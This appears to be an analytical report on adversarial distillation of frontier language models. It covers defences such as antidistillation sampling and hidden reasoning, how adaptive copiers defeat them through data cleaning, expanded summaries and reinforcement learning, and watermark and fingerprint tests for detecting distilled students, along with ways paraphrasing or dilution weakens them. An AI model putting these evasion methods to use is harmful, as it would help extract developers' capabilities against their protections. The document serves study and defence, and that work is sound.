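The paraphrasing result doesn't rule out the kind of trace rewriting that Ma and colleagues propose, because Jiang's paraphraser only reworded answers and wasn't set up to find changes that would harm a student. Jiang also deliberately chose a student that was already capable. If the student had little to learn from the teacher, its scores would stay close together whether or not a defence worked. The tests therefore probably make the defences look weaker than they would be against a copier trying to teach its model something new.

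In another respect, Jiang's results make the defences look stronger than they would be in practice, because the copier did nothing to clean up its data. A real copier would check the mathematics answers against known solutions and discard the wrong ones. It might also stop training on bare answers if it noticed that they were ruining its student model's mathematics. Removing the working would also make answers much less useful to honest customers. Labs hide the reasoning that comes before an answer, but someone who asks for a proof still expects to see its steps.

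### Tests against copiers who adapt

Libon and colleagues argue that calling a defence effective means little without saying which copier it is supposed to stop. They describe a copier by its query budget (the number of requests it can send), its data budget (the number of different prompts it has) and its interface profile (what the API lets it do and see, such as whether it can write the start of a reply or read token probabilities).

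A copier is limited by both the number of questions it has and the number of requests it can send. With 5,000 questions and 5,000 requests, it can ask each question once. With 20,000 requests, it can ask again when an answer is wrong. Fraudulent accounts let a copier send more requests, but good prompts take a lot of work to write, which helps explain why labs would use their own customers' questions to get answers from Claude.

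Libon and colleagues repeated the original test of antidistillation sampling with the same 5,231 questions from GSM8K and the same student model, Llama-3.2-3B. The weakest copier they considered made one request per question and had no special access. After cleaning up the collected text on its own computer, even this copier did much better than the original results suggested. The clean-up needed no further requests and no knowledge of how the defence worked. The researchers then varied the number of requests and whether the copier could write the start of each reply. They concluded that small changes like these can reverse the conclusion about whether a defence works.

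*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with a different method. Its copier gave more weight to the examples from which the student would learn most. Against the best existing defences, students trained this way recovered substantially more mathematical ability than the usual tests suggest. The researchers also built a defence that needs less compute, which combines the teacher's choices with those of a small proxy student. Defences that need more compute had seemed much more robust than this one, but they lost most of their lead against the more careful copier. This suggests that some of the progress in the field came from testing defences against weak copiers.

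### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Most of these tests measure the student as soon as it has finished copying. A lab that wants a competitive model would then train the student with reinforcement learning, and Javaheri and colleagues tested whether the defences still work after this training.

They first compared ways of training small open models on mathematics. Reinforcement learning nearly always beat distillation, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either one alone. The reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward successes that the student already achieves now and then. If the student solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

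$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With 16 attempts at a problem, the number DeepSeek used for R1, a student model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 1.6% chance of producing at least one correct answer to learn from. If distillation raises its success rate to 2%, that chance rises to 28%. The student still fails most of the time, so a test at that point would suggest that copying had achieved little, even though the student now produces correct answers often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it.

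A defence can lower a student's score without removing the benefit of copying. Javaheri and colleagues trained a very small student on the outputs of a teacher protected by antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three made the student worse immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the students trained on outputs from the two weaker settings nearly matched one trained on unprotected outputs. They also did better than a student trained only with reinforcement learning, so even the protected outputs were worth copying. The damage from the strongest setting lasted, but that setting made the teacher nearly useless to everyone.

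Summaries of a model's reasoning did no better at hindering copiers. In a test with open models, a weak model expanded summaries of a Qwen teacher's reasoning into full-length reasoning, and a Llama student trained on the result. This student lagged behind one trained on the real traces, but the gap on the harder problems essentially vanished after both went through reinforcement learning. The expanded text only had to be good enough to get the student started and didn't have to match the teacher's actual reasoning.

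The researchers repeated this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using the summaries that the companies' APIs return. For Claude and GPT, but not Gemini, they could compare the results with those of students trained on the original hidden reasoning, and again found similar performance. They disclosed their results to all three companies before publication.

OpenAI's evidence points the other way. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* stresses that protecting exact reasoning is important for cyber safety. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's students learned coding and defensive security better from exact traces than from high-level summaries, and that the advantage remained after a light round of reinforcement learning. This doesn't flatly contradict the Oxford result, because a longer round might have closed the gap, and OpenAI's students apparently learned from summaries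 that nobody had expanded first. Security work is also harder than the mathematics that Javaheri and colleagues used, and a short summary of a long job may leave out steps that a student can't reconstruct.

Javaheri and colleagues couldn't afford to train student models of more than 3 billion parameters with reinforcement learning, and they didn't attack the companies' best models. Nobody has publicly shown that summaries are as good as full reasoning for training a near-frontier model to do a day's programming. But the Oxford experiments show that a test that stops after distillation can't settle the question. The researchers count Anthropic's August 2026 risk report among the evaluations that stopped there.

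### Are cost and delay enough?

A defence can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop copying. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student's ability depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power it has for training. If a defence makes the copier need more of both, the student may be weaker or be finished later. Diao and colleagues argue that under their method, a copier has to either send more requests from each account, which makes the accounts easier to catch, or collect for longer, by which time the copied model may no longer be among the best.

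The two ends of Anthropic's range, reductions of 90% and 99%, would delay a copier by very different amounts. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to train smaller models with R1. A copier that could extract a million reasoning traces a day would have that many within a day. If defences cut its daily total by 90%, it would need eight days, which would hardly affect its plans. With a 99% cut it would need 80 days, and the teacher's developer might have released a better model by then.

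This calculation assumes that the copier insists on exact reasoning. If expanded summaries are good enough, the copier can avoid most of the delay. Javaheri and colleagues say that expanding summaries costs little compared with the reinforcement learning a serious lab would pay for anyway. They still think summaries are worth keeping, because they make the copier do some extra work and stop private information from leaking. Grades are even harder to protect. When a copier asks Claude for a numerical score of its student model's answers, Anthropic can make the score less useful only by making it wrong or refusing to give it.

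Refusal may be practical in a few dangerous subjects, but Anthropic would have little to sell if its models also refused to explain proofs or fix code. Javaheri and colleagues consider it reasonable for Claude Fable 5 to refuse requests about cybersecurity, even though this inconveniences some honest users, and note that the refusals reportedly foiled an attempt to copy its cyber skills. But Zhipu, which made the attempt, switched to less protected models.

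Anthropic warns that copiers will turn to less protected models unless other developers and platforms adopt similar defences, 许 reports. Those companies have a financial reason not to, because copiers pay for what they use. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of such traffic. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, a competitor that accepted this traffic would take in $10 million for each trillion tokens.

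## Can a finished model be shown to have been distilled?

Outsiders can examine a finished model, even though they can't see the account records that Anthropic uses to link a campaign to a company. Anyone can question a chatbot, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have released the parameters of many of their models, so researchers can also see the probability those models give each token. If training on Claude's text leaves a recognisable trace in a student model, researchers can look for it in the model's answers and in these probabilities.

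### Models that give the wrong name

After DeepSeek released V3, users noticed that the model called itself ChatGPT. Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem* attributes this to ChatGPT output in V3's training data, but DeepSeek did not necessarily collect that output from OpenAI. In a statement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base, the version before chat training, only on web pages and e-books. The web contains many pasted ChatGPT conversations. If "ChatGPT" is the most common completion of "I am an AI assistant called" in its training data, a model will tend to give that name unless its developer trains it to give another.

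Models also commonly misidentify themselves. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of 190 models with short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages. About 60% of the models gave another model's name at least once, though the median model did so in under 1% of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. The DeepSeek answer more likely reflects how often Chinese text about chatbots mentions DeepSeek than any distillation by Anthropic.

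A model that keeps giving the same wrong name for itself is more suspicious. When three versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2 gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95 to 100% of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers but used more than a dozen different ones, which looks more like confusion than copying.

Developers can easily remove this evidence. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, another LessWrong post, reports that Kimi K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 runs on 17 July 2026 and in none three days later, probably because Moonshot had changed something on its servers. A developer can also replace "Claude" with its own model's name in the training data, so a model that gives the right name may still have been distilled from Claude.

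The same post summarises tests by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. When he wrote the start of K3's reply himself, K3 completed it with identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Real Claude models never give these as their own names, so K3 probably didn't learn them from Claude's descriptions of itself. Programmers use the identifiers in their software to select a model, so they appear in public code as well as in logs of requests.

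*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models with prompts designed to trick them into giving a false identity. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B claimed to be another model in 21% of attempts, and the chat version never did. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rate was 29% for the base version and 8% for the chat version. The paper interprets this as a sign that base models are more heavily distilled. Web text explains the difference at least as well, because base models learn mostly from it and chat training then teaches them their own names.

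### Similar answers

A student may also resemble its teacher in style, mistakes or how it orders an argument. Lee and colleagues had a model rate, from 1 to 5, how similar 11 other models' answers were to those of one version of GPT-4o. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Alibaba's Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63.

To check that the score responds to distillation, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on their evaluation data. Its similarity score on one set of questions rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three, but they apparently trained and tested it on the same questions, which makes a rise almost inevitable. The scores also have no error rate. Nobody knows how similar two independently developed models would be if both were trained on the same websites and trained to write the tidy answers users prefer.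 Microsoft's Phi-4 scored the same as Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, and Microsoft is OpenAI's partner, so a high score can't show that anyone broke the rules.

Style can point to the wrong teacher, too. The LessWrong post on Kimi K3 counted phrases in replies to scenarios that reward lying. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 88% of its replies with phrases like "I want to be direct with you", K3 did so in 11%, and GPT-5.2 never did. K3 used em dashes in 95% of replies, close to GPT-5.2's 92%, while Sonnet used none. On this evidence K3 resembles GPT more than Claude, although Anthropic says Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude. The comparison is exploratory because the author picked the phrases by hand, but a lab could plausibly copy Claude's coding without its conversational style.

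### Watermarks that a student inherits

The teacher's developer can get much better evidence by preparing in advance. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a way to hide a pattern in a model's text. Before each new token, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which part of the vocabulary to favour, and the developer slightly raises the probability of the tokens in that part. The favoured part changes at every step, so readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens in the text.

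Suppose the favoured tokens make up a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary. Ordinary text of $T$ tokens should then contain about $\gamma T$ of them by chance. If it contains $g$, the test is

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

which gives the excess in standard deviations. With 1,000 tokens and a share of 0.25, chance would produce about 250 favoured tokens. If there are 300, the excess is 50, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{187.5} \approx 13.7$, and $z$ is about 3.65. By the usual approximation, ordinary text would score that high about once in 7,600 tests.

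*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a student trained on watermarked text inherits a faint version of the watermark's bias. The paper calls this radioactivity, a term from earlier research on images. The researchers had a Llama 2 model write 100,000 watermarked instructions and answers, mixed these with unmarked ones in various proportions, and trained an older Llama model on each mixture.

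The student picks up the bias only for tokens that follow sequences it saw in training, so checking its ordinary output reveals little. The researchers fed marked text through the student and checked, at each position, whether its most likely next token was a favoured one. When 5% of the training data was marked, a model that hadn't trained on marked text would have had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring as high. The researchers didn't need any of the student's training text. If they could only chat with the student, they needed about 10% marked data and roughly 10,000 queries.

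A lab that has kept its logs can get stronger evidence of distillation, even if most of the logged text went to other people. In one test, only 5% of the logged text had gone into the student's training data, the same share as the copier's requests in the earlier proxy-service example. A result that strong would occur by chance with a probability of about $10^{-16}$.

The effect also occurs with reasoning traces. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on a larger model's mathematical reasoning, watermarked using three methods. All three watermarks carried over to the students, which improved about as much as a student trained on unmarked reasoning. One of the methods was SynthID, which Google uses in Gemini. If Google also watermarks the text it sends to API customers, it may already be able to test the open Chinese models for distillation from Gemini.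 This was an easy case, though, because all the training data was watermarked and the researchers tested the students on the same data.

### What weakens the signal

Copiers mix text from many sources, which dilutes the bias. Suppose the share of favoured tokens falls from 30% to 26%, against 25% by chance. In 1,000 tokens, $z$ drops from 3.65 to 0.73, which could easily occur by chance. A tester can compensate by scoring more text, because $z$ grows with the square root of the number of tokens. At 26%, it takes 25,000 tokens to return $z$ to 3.65.

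Paraphrasing damages the watermark more because the rewording model selects tokens without using the key. Translation should have a similar effect. A tester who doesn't know what the copier collected may also test the model on the wrong kind of text. When Sander and colleagues trained a student on watermarked English text and tested it in other languages, chance would produce the weakest result about once in 130 tests.

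Further training hides the bias but may not remove it. After a second round of training on text written by people, the probability of getting the result by chance rose from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, which is still strong evidence. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that students lose a learned watermark when they train on normal text. The two findings are compatible because a student may stop writing visibly marked text but keep a bias that a more sensitive test can find. These experiments did not include the long reinforcement learning that a competitive lab would use after distillation.

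A careless test can also flag a model that never trained on watermarked text. If the tester prompts the model with watermarked text, the model may repeat parts of it, and the test then counts the tester's own watermark as evidence. In the 2024 study, this mistake gave such a model an average p-value below $10^{-30}$. When the researchers excluded repeated sequences, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for a model that never trained on watermarked text.

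### Fingerprints and tests without a watermark

A watermark for identifying AI-written text isn't designed to survive distillation. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) adapted antidistillation sampling to make one that is in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*. Their method favours the tokens most likely to teach a student the hidden pattern, rather than tokens that harm the student. They trained 100 students on marked answers and 100 on unmarked ones, then tested the hardest case, in which the lab can only chat with the student and doesn't know what kind of model it is. The test detected 55% of the marked students and flagged none of the others. An ordinary watermark detected 24%.

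The test raised no false alarms in 100 trials, which is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The fingerprint also made the teacher worse. At this strength, the teacher solved 67% of the school mathematics problems, compared with about 80% with a weaker fingerprint. Xu and colleagues expect labs to mark only the answers they send to suspected copiers. That would spare most customers the drop in quality, but it would also dilute the fingerprint.

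Another fingerprint, PROSE, is tied to a particular subject. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), it appeared in 57 of 100 test answers when 50 of a student model's 1,000 training examples were about that subject. The threshold for a positive result was 22. The fingerprint did not appear without those examples or in answers to unrelated questions. PROSE suits a lab that wants to protect one valuable skill, but it would miss a copier who collected answers on other subjects.

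All these methods require the lab to mark its text before anyone copies it. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, tried to do without a mark:

1. They took 500 questions that the suspected student had supposedly sent to the teacher.
2. They trained 50 comparison models on the teacher's reasoning about those questions, and 50 on ordinary reference answers.
3. They measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning, token by token.
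4. They checked which group the suspect resembled.

A single question identified under a tenth of the distilled models at a false-positive rate of 5%. Combining the evidence from all 500 questions separated the two groups completely, and the test caught every distilled suspect at a significance level of 2%. The signal was weaker for suspects trained on paraphrased reasoning, but the test still flagged them at the 5% level.

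The number of comparison models limits how certain the result can be. If none of $M$ independent models scores as high as the suspect, the test reports a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{M+1}$$

so 50 models can't take it below about 2%. A result of 1 in 1,000 would require 999 independent models, which would be very expensive at near-frontier size. Chen and Du also acknowledge that they assumed the auditor knew some of the suspect's training questions and trained the comparison models in the same way as the suspect. And their independent models hadn't learned from any other AI's reasoning. An accused lab could say that it had used traces from an open model, and the study doesn't show whether the test could tell the difference.

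*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether someone built a model from another model's parameters. That would help to catch a company that renamed an open model, but people who distill Claude don't have its parameters. The table compares the published results.

| Test | Must the lab mark its text first? | Cases detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint (Xu and colleagues) | yes | 55% | 0 of 100 unmarked students |
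| Ordinary watermark, same study | yes | 24% | 0 of 100 unmarked students |
| Comparison models (Chen and Du) | no | 100% | about 2% at most |
| Shared parameters (*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*) | no | 80–90% | 5–10% of positive results |

Chen and Du's test looks best in the table only because they tried it under much easier conditions. The false-alarm figures may also be too low for real cases. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports that its watermark test flagged students of an unmarked teacher slightly more often than the intended 1%, and recommends including such students when setting the threshold.

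### What would a positive result prove?

A sound positive result from a watermark test would show that the teacher's text was in the student's training data, or in that of a model the student was built on, but not who collected the text. A lab could have bought transcripts, scraped answers customers had posted, or downloaded one of the datasets of Claude's reasoning that Qian found on Hugging Face. A start-up that adapts an open Qwen model could also inherit a bias from Alibaba's training without having used Claude.

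A positive result wouldn't show that anyone broke the rules. Anthropic's customers own their outputs, and someone who downloads a published answer may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms. The result also wouldn't show how much the text improved the student, even if a probability of one in a billion made the tester very sure the text was in the training data. The PROSE fingerprint was detectable when only 5% of the training examples carried it.

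A lab could get closer to identifying the collector by using a separate watermark key for each suspected campaign. If Alibaba's suspected accounts received text marked with one key and a Qwen model later showed that key's bias, that would link the accounts to the model. Alibaba could still say that a reseller had run the accounts and sold the text, but it would have to explain how the text ended up in Qwen's training data.

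A negative result would prove much less. The copier might have paraphrased the text or collected it before the lab started marking its output. If the copier used Claude only to grade its student model's answers, the training data may contain no text by Claude.

No lab appears to have published a watermark, fingerprint or similar statistical test for any of the accused Chinese models. In February 2026, Anthropic supported its accusations with counts of exchanges and accounts (Fortune, 2026), and its later accusations also rest mainly on traffic. Traffic is evidence that the labs collected outputs from Anthropic's models, but linking those outputs to a particular finished model still depends on Anthropic's account of what the labs were doing. Xu and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that companies lacked statistically grounded methods to support such claims. The methods have improved since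 then, and Anthropic has logs that it could use for a test like Chen and Du's.

If a lab publishes a watermark result, outsiders will need to know that it chose the key in advance. A lab that tried 7,600 keys on a model that wasn't distilled from its own would expect about one of them to give a $z$ of 3.65 or more. The lab could avoid the suspicion that it had searched for such a key by depositing its key with an independent auditor before sending out any marked text. The auditor could then test the suspected model with the real key and thousands of random ones, and only the real key should stand out.

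## How much capability spreads through distillation?

Distillation has helped Chinese developers, but nobody outside their companies can say how much. It probably gives them a valuable head start in the later stages of training, especially in subjects where their own models are weak. The public evidence doesn't confirm some American officials' claim that distillation is the main source of these developers' progress.

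In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the accused companies' strategy for developing AI. According to the story in AsiaOne, a US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner told the Senate in April that distillation clearly provides a boost, but that several other factors matter at least as much.

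In its April memorandum, the White House conceded that distilled copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they may look comparable on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. This is compatible with the official's claim, because a copy can fall short of its teacher and still be much better than anything its developer would have built alone. But Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argues that the memorandum was already out of date, and cites the cyber skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. A model that only imitates its teacher will struggle to surpass it, but further training with reinforcement learning removes that limit. Nathan Lambert points out in his newsletter Interconnects that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, which he believes had helped to train it.

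### Copying compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek ran one of the clearest tests of what distillation can do. It took one base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and trained it in two ways. One version learned from the 800,000 R1 samples. The other had no teacher and went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the results:

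| Test | Distilled from R1 | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.1% | 55.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2% | 40.2% |

Distillation won every test, whereas reinforcement learning nearly always won in the Oxford experiments by Javaheri and colleagues.

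The teachers explain much of the difference. R1 has 671 billion parameters and solved 79.8% of the AIME problems. The main teacher in the Oxford study had 14 billion parameters and had learned through reinforcement learning on the kind of problems the students practised on. A student that copied it therefore learned much of what it could have learned from reinforcement learning directly. The Oxford researchers also used the same questions for both methods, whereas DeepSeek's 800,000 samples covered subjects that its reinforcement learning did not.

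The measured advantage of distillation also depends on the tests used. Javaheri and colleagues averaged scores on three sets of mathematics problems, including the school-level GSM8K. In DeepSeek's results, the advantage was 25.6 points on competition problems but only 2.7 on MATH-500, where both versions scored above 90%. A strong teacher seems to help most with problems that the student would rarely solve by itself.

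Both studies suggest that combining distillation with reinforcement learning works better than distillation alone. The combination worked best in the Oxford study, and DeepSeek expected its distilled models to improve substantially if someone added the reinforcement learning it had left out. The important question is therefore how much distillation still adds after a long period of reinforcement learning, which the Oxford group could measure only in small models.

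For large models, the best evidence comes from R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1. DeepSeek made it by training its V3 base model with reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished R1, which also learned from worked examples and went through several more training stages, scored only two points higher. The extra training improved other skills much more. On a test of following instructions precisely, R1 scored 83.3% and R1-Zero 46.6%.

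One objection is that V3's training data already included a great deal of reasoning from the web, some of it generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. With reinforcement learning alone, it solved 22.3% of the AIME problems, against 7.9% for the ordinary chat version. These are DeepSeek's own results, and the company has an interest in showing that it didn't need OpenAI. But they make it hard to argue that a Chinese lab can build a reasoning model only by copying one.

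### How few examples are enough?

Distillation used to transfer less capability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the models had learned ChatGPT's confident style more than its ability, and they barely improved on tasks that those answers didn't cover.

Two years later, base models were stronger and copiers could train on reasoning traces. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1* (2025), trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. The Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50%. DeepSeek used 800 times as many samples to bring a Qwen model of the same size to 72.6%. The comparison is rough, because the teacher models and starting Qwen versions differed and AIME has only 30 questions.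 Still, the first thousand examples appear to raise the score far more than any later thousand.

A likely reason is that the base model already has much of the necessary knowledge, and training on the examples teaches it to use that knowledge over a long solution. This would also explain the disappointing results of 2023, since a few examples can't add an ability the base model lacks.

If so, labs have to cut copying by a very large amount to hold a copier back. A defence that reduced a copier's take from a million traces a day to 10,000 would still let it collect ten sets the size of the *s1* data every day. The copier would have to choose its examples well, as Muennighoff and colleagues did when they picked their 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation gave "significant uplift" in areas such as coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges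 than the campaigns collected, but its September report gives no figures.

The ability that spreads through distillation can be narrow. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model has 1.5 billion parameters, few enough to run on a laptop. It solved 28.9% of the AIME mathematics problems, three times as many as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, which doesn't write long reasoning before it answers. But it scored lower than GPT-4o on graduate-level science (33.8% against 49.9%) and only about half as high on programming. Someone who saw only the mathematics scores would badly overestimate how much of a leading model's ability the small model has.

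### How much text did the campaigns collect?

Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. If each contained 2,000 tokens, Alibaba would have collected about 300 billion tokens. The table compares that with the amount of data used in three stages of training well-documented models.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Alibaba's estimated 300 billion, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
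| Pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 2% as large |
| Fine-tuning of Olmo 3, an open American model | 20 billion | 15 times as large |
| Fine-tuning of DeepSeek-R1 (an outside estimate) | 6.4 billion | 47 times as large |

A model learns from trillions of tokens of general text in pretraining and from a much smaller set of chosen answers in fine-tuning. By this estimate, Alibaba collected far too little to pretrain a model and far more than it needed for fine-tuning.

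The figure of 2,000 tokens per exchange is an assumption. In February, Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 when it estimated the size of the earlier campaigns. At those rates, Alibaba's total would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 10 to 26% of V3's pretraining data.

But the higher figures probably count the same text many times, because a coding agent sends back the whole conversation with every request. If a job takes 50 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens, the last request carries 50,000 tokens and the average exchange about 25,000, though only 1,000 of them are new each time. Some exchanges also produced no text for a student model to imitate, because the copier wanted a grade or help with its own software.

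Even by the low estimates, distillation yields more than enough data for fine-tuning, which weakens one of Lambert's early arguments. In February he judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. Anthropic has since attributed 12.1 million exchanges over two weeks in July to DeepSeek. At 2,000 tokens each, that is about 24 billion tokens, more than the fine-tuning set that Lambert and his colleagues built for Olmo 3.

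### What distilled data does in a training run

Lambert's other arguments are about how labs use the data and don't depend on the size of the campaigns. In a later piece, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he explains that copied answers mainly go into fine-tuning, often in sets that cover around a million prompts. The lab then has to generate and filter more data of its own and refine the model with extensive reinforcement learning. As labs have used more reinforcement learning, the copied answers have contributed less to the model's final performance.

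He expects distillation to help most when a lab enters a new subject. His example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American models are far ahead. Even there, the strongest model isn't always the best teacher. The teams behind two open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, found it very hard to improve their recipes by switching to the strongest models, and a smaller model was often a better teacher.

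In the blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a developer at the AI company Zyphra argues that cutting off access to American models would not seriously slow Chinese labs, because the large gains come from reinforcement learning. A lab can get the first successes this training needs without copying another model's answers, for example by sampling many attempts and training on the best. Labs more often struggle to build varied practice tasks and reliable checks. Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, so the author isn't neutral.

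The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues the opposite in *Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (2026). It stresses that copiers also use American models as graders in reinforcement learning. Judging whether an agent has correctly translated a whole codebase into another programming language, for example, takes a very capable model.

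Lambert answers this kind of argument by saying that model graders are messy and that labs can't afford to use a model like Claude Fable 5 at every step. But Zhipu allegedly used the older Claude Opus 4.6 for grading, and cheap access through proxies makes cost less of an obstacle. DeepSeek's experience suggests that a good grader would be valuable. The company found it hard to build reliable rewards for tasks such as writing, so it relied on human examples there and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. The case that distillation has a large effect is therefore strongest for work that no simple program can check.

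CNAS also argues that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for competitive companies to put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help them. Their effort is good evidence of some benefit, but not of a large one, because distillation is cheap. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 300 billion tokens would cost $3 million, and resellers charge much less. A company the size of Alibaba might reasonably spend that on a small improvement.

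The harder question is what Chinese labs would use instead. American labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. CNAS notes that this industry is less developed in China, and suggests that Chinese labs may depend on American models to fill the gap. The Zyphra developer thinks China has plenty of experts to hire, and that its labs prefer models because they are cheaper and less trouble than people. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts that a Chinese data industry would grow to meet the demand. It also predicts that losing distillation would set some labs back temporarily, and would hurt independent labs most because they don't have a large technology company's data. If that's right, distillation could matter a lot for Moonshot's next model but little for China's progress over several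 years.

Distillation may also save computing power, even if it doesn't make the final model better. Generating good training data takes a lot of computing power. Lambert's team used millions of hours of processor time, on a supercomputer and in the cloud, to generate data for Olmo 3. A Chinese lab that gets its data from Claude can use its scarce chips for something else, which a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters was the attraction. The lab also needs to get the answer to a hard question from an American model only once, and can then reuse it as often as it likes.

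### What Chinese documents show

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These show that distillation has moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Companies have built software to automate it, and they hire specialists to prepare the material.

The papers also show what researchers wanted from American models. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described training a smaller model on GPT-4o's plans for dividing a programming problem among several AI agents.

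These examples are good evidence of distillation that doesn't depend on anyone's account logs. But they mostly concern small models and specific skills, and GPT-4o was nearly two years old when the Meituan paper appeared. The documents can show that distillation is common, but they don't measure how much it adds to a company's best model. The government documents are also weaker evidence of a campaign against American labs than they might appear. A policy package from eight agencies in January encourages manufacturers to use distillation to make AI cheaper, but the documents contain no instruction to distil American models.

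Some Chinese researchers worry about dependence on distillation. The Shanghai team that trained a Qwen model on answers from o1 warned that relying too much on it could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies must break free of "their reliance on shortcuts". These remarks suggest that reliance on distillation is widespread, though people who warn against it have a reason to stress its importance.

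The Special Competitive Studies Project, another Washington think tank, published a report in October. The report's companion page, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, combines the exchange counts that Anthropic disclosed in February and June, a chart of American and Chinese models' scores on a general index of ability, and examples of Chinese state bodies using the models. It labels the exchange counts as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified, so they aren't a second source for Anthropic's claims.

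SCSP's chart fits poorly with the idea that distillation drives changes in the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before the period they describe, and the gap widened during it. But earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and American labs may have sped up in 2025. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and recognises that Chinese engineers have made real advances.

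### Errors in the US advisory

Some of what the agencies published can't be right as written, even though they had access to information that the public doesn't. They list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025 (Lambert, 2026, in *Open Language Models*). At least eight of the 12 models came out later, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.

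The agencies may have meant the updated models that DeepSeek released under the R1 and V3 names during 2025. That would explain some of the list, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is too recent for the dates the agencies give. It would also mean that most of the list is unrelated to the original R1, the model that brought China closest to the American frontier on SCSP's chart.

The list also leaves out o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that was available before R1 and would have been the obvious one to copy. It includes GPT-4o, but GPT-4o solved only 9.3% of the AIME problems, so R1 could hardly have learned to solve 79.8% from its answers. DeepSeek might still have used o1, but the agencies don't present evidence that it did.

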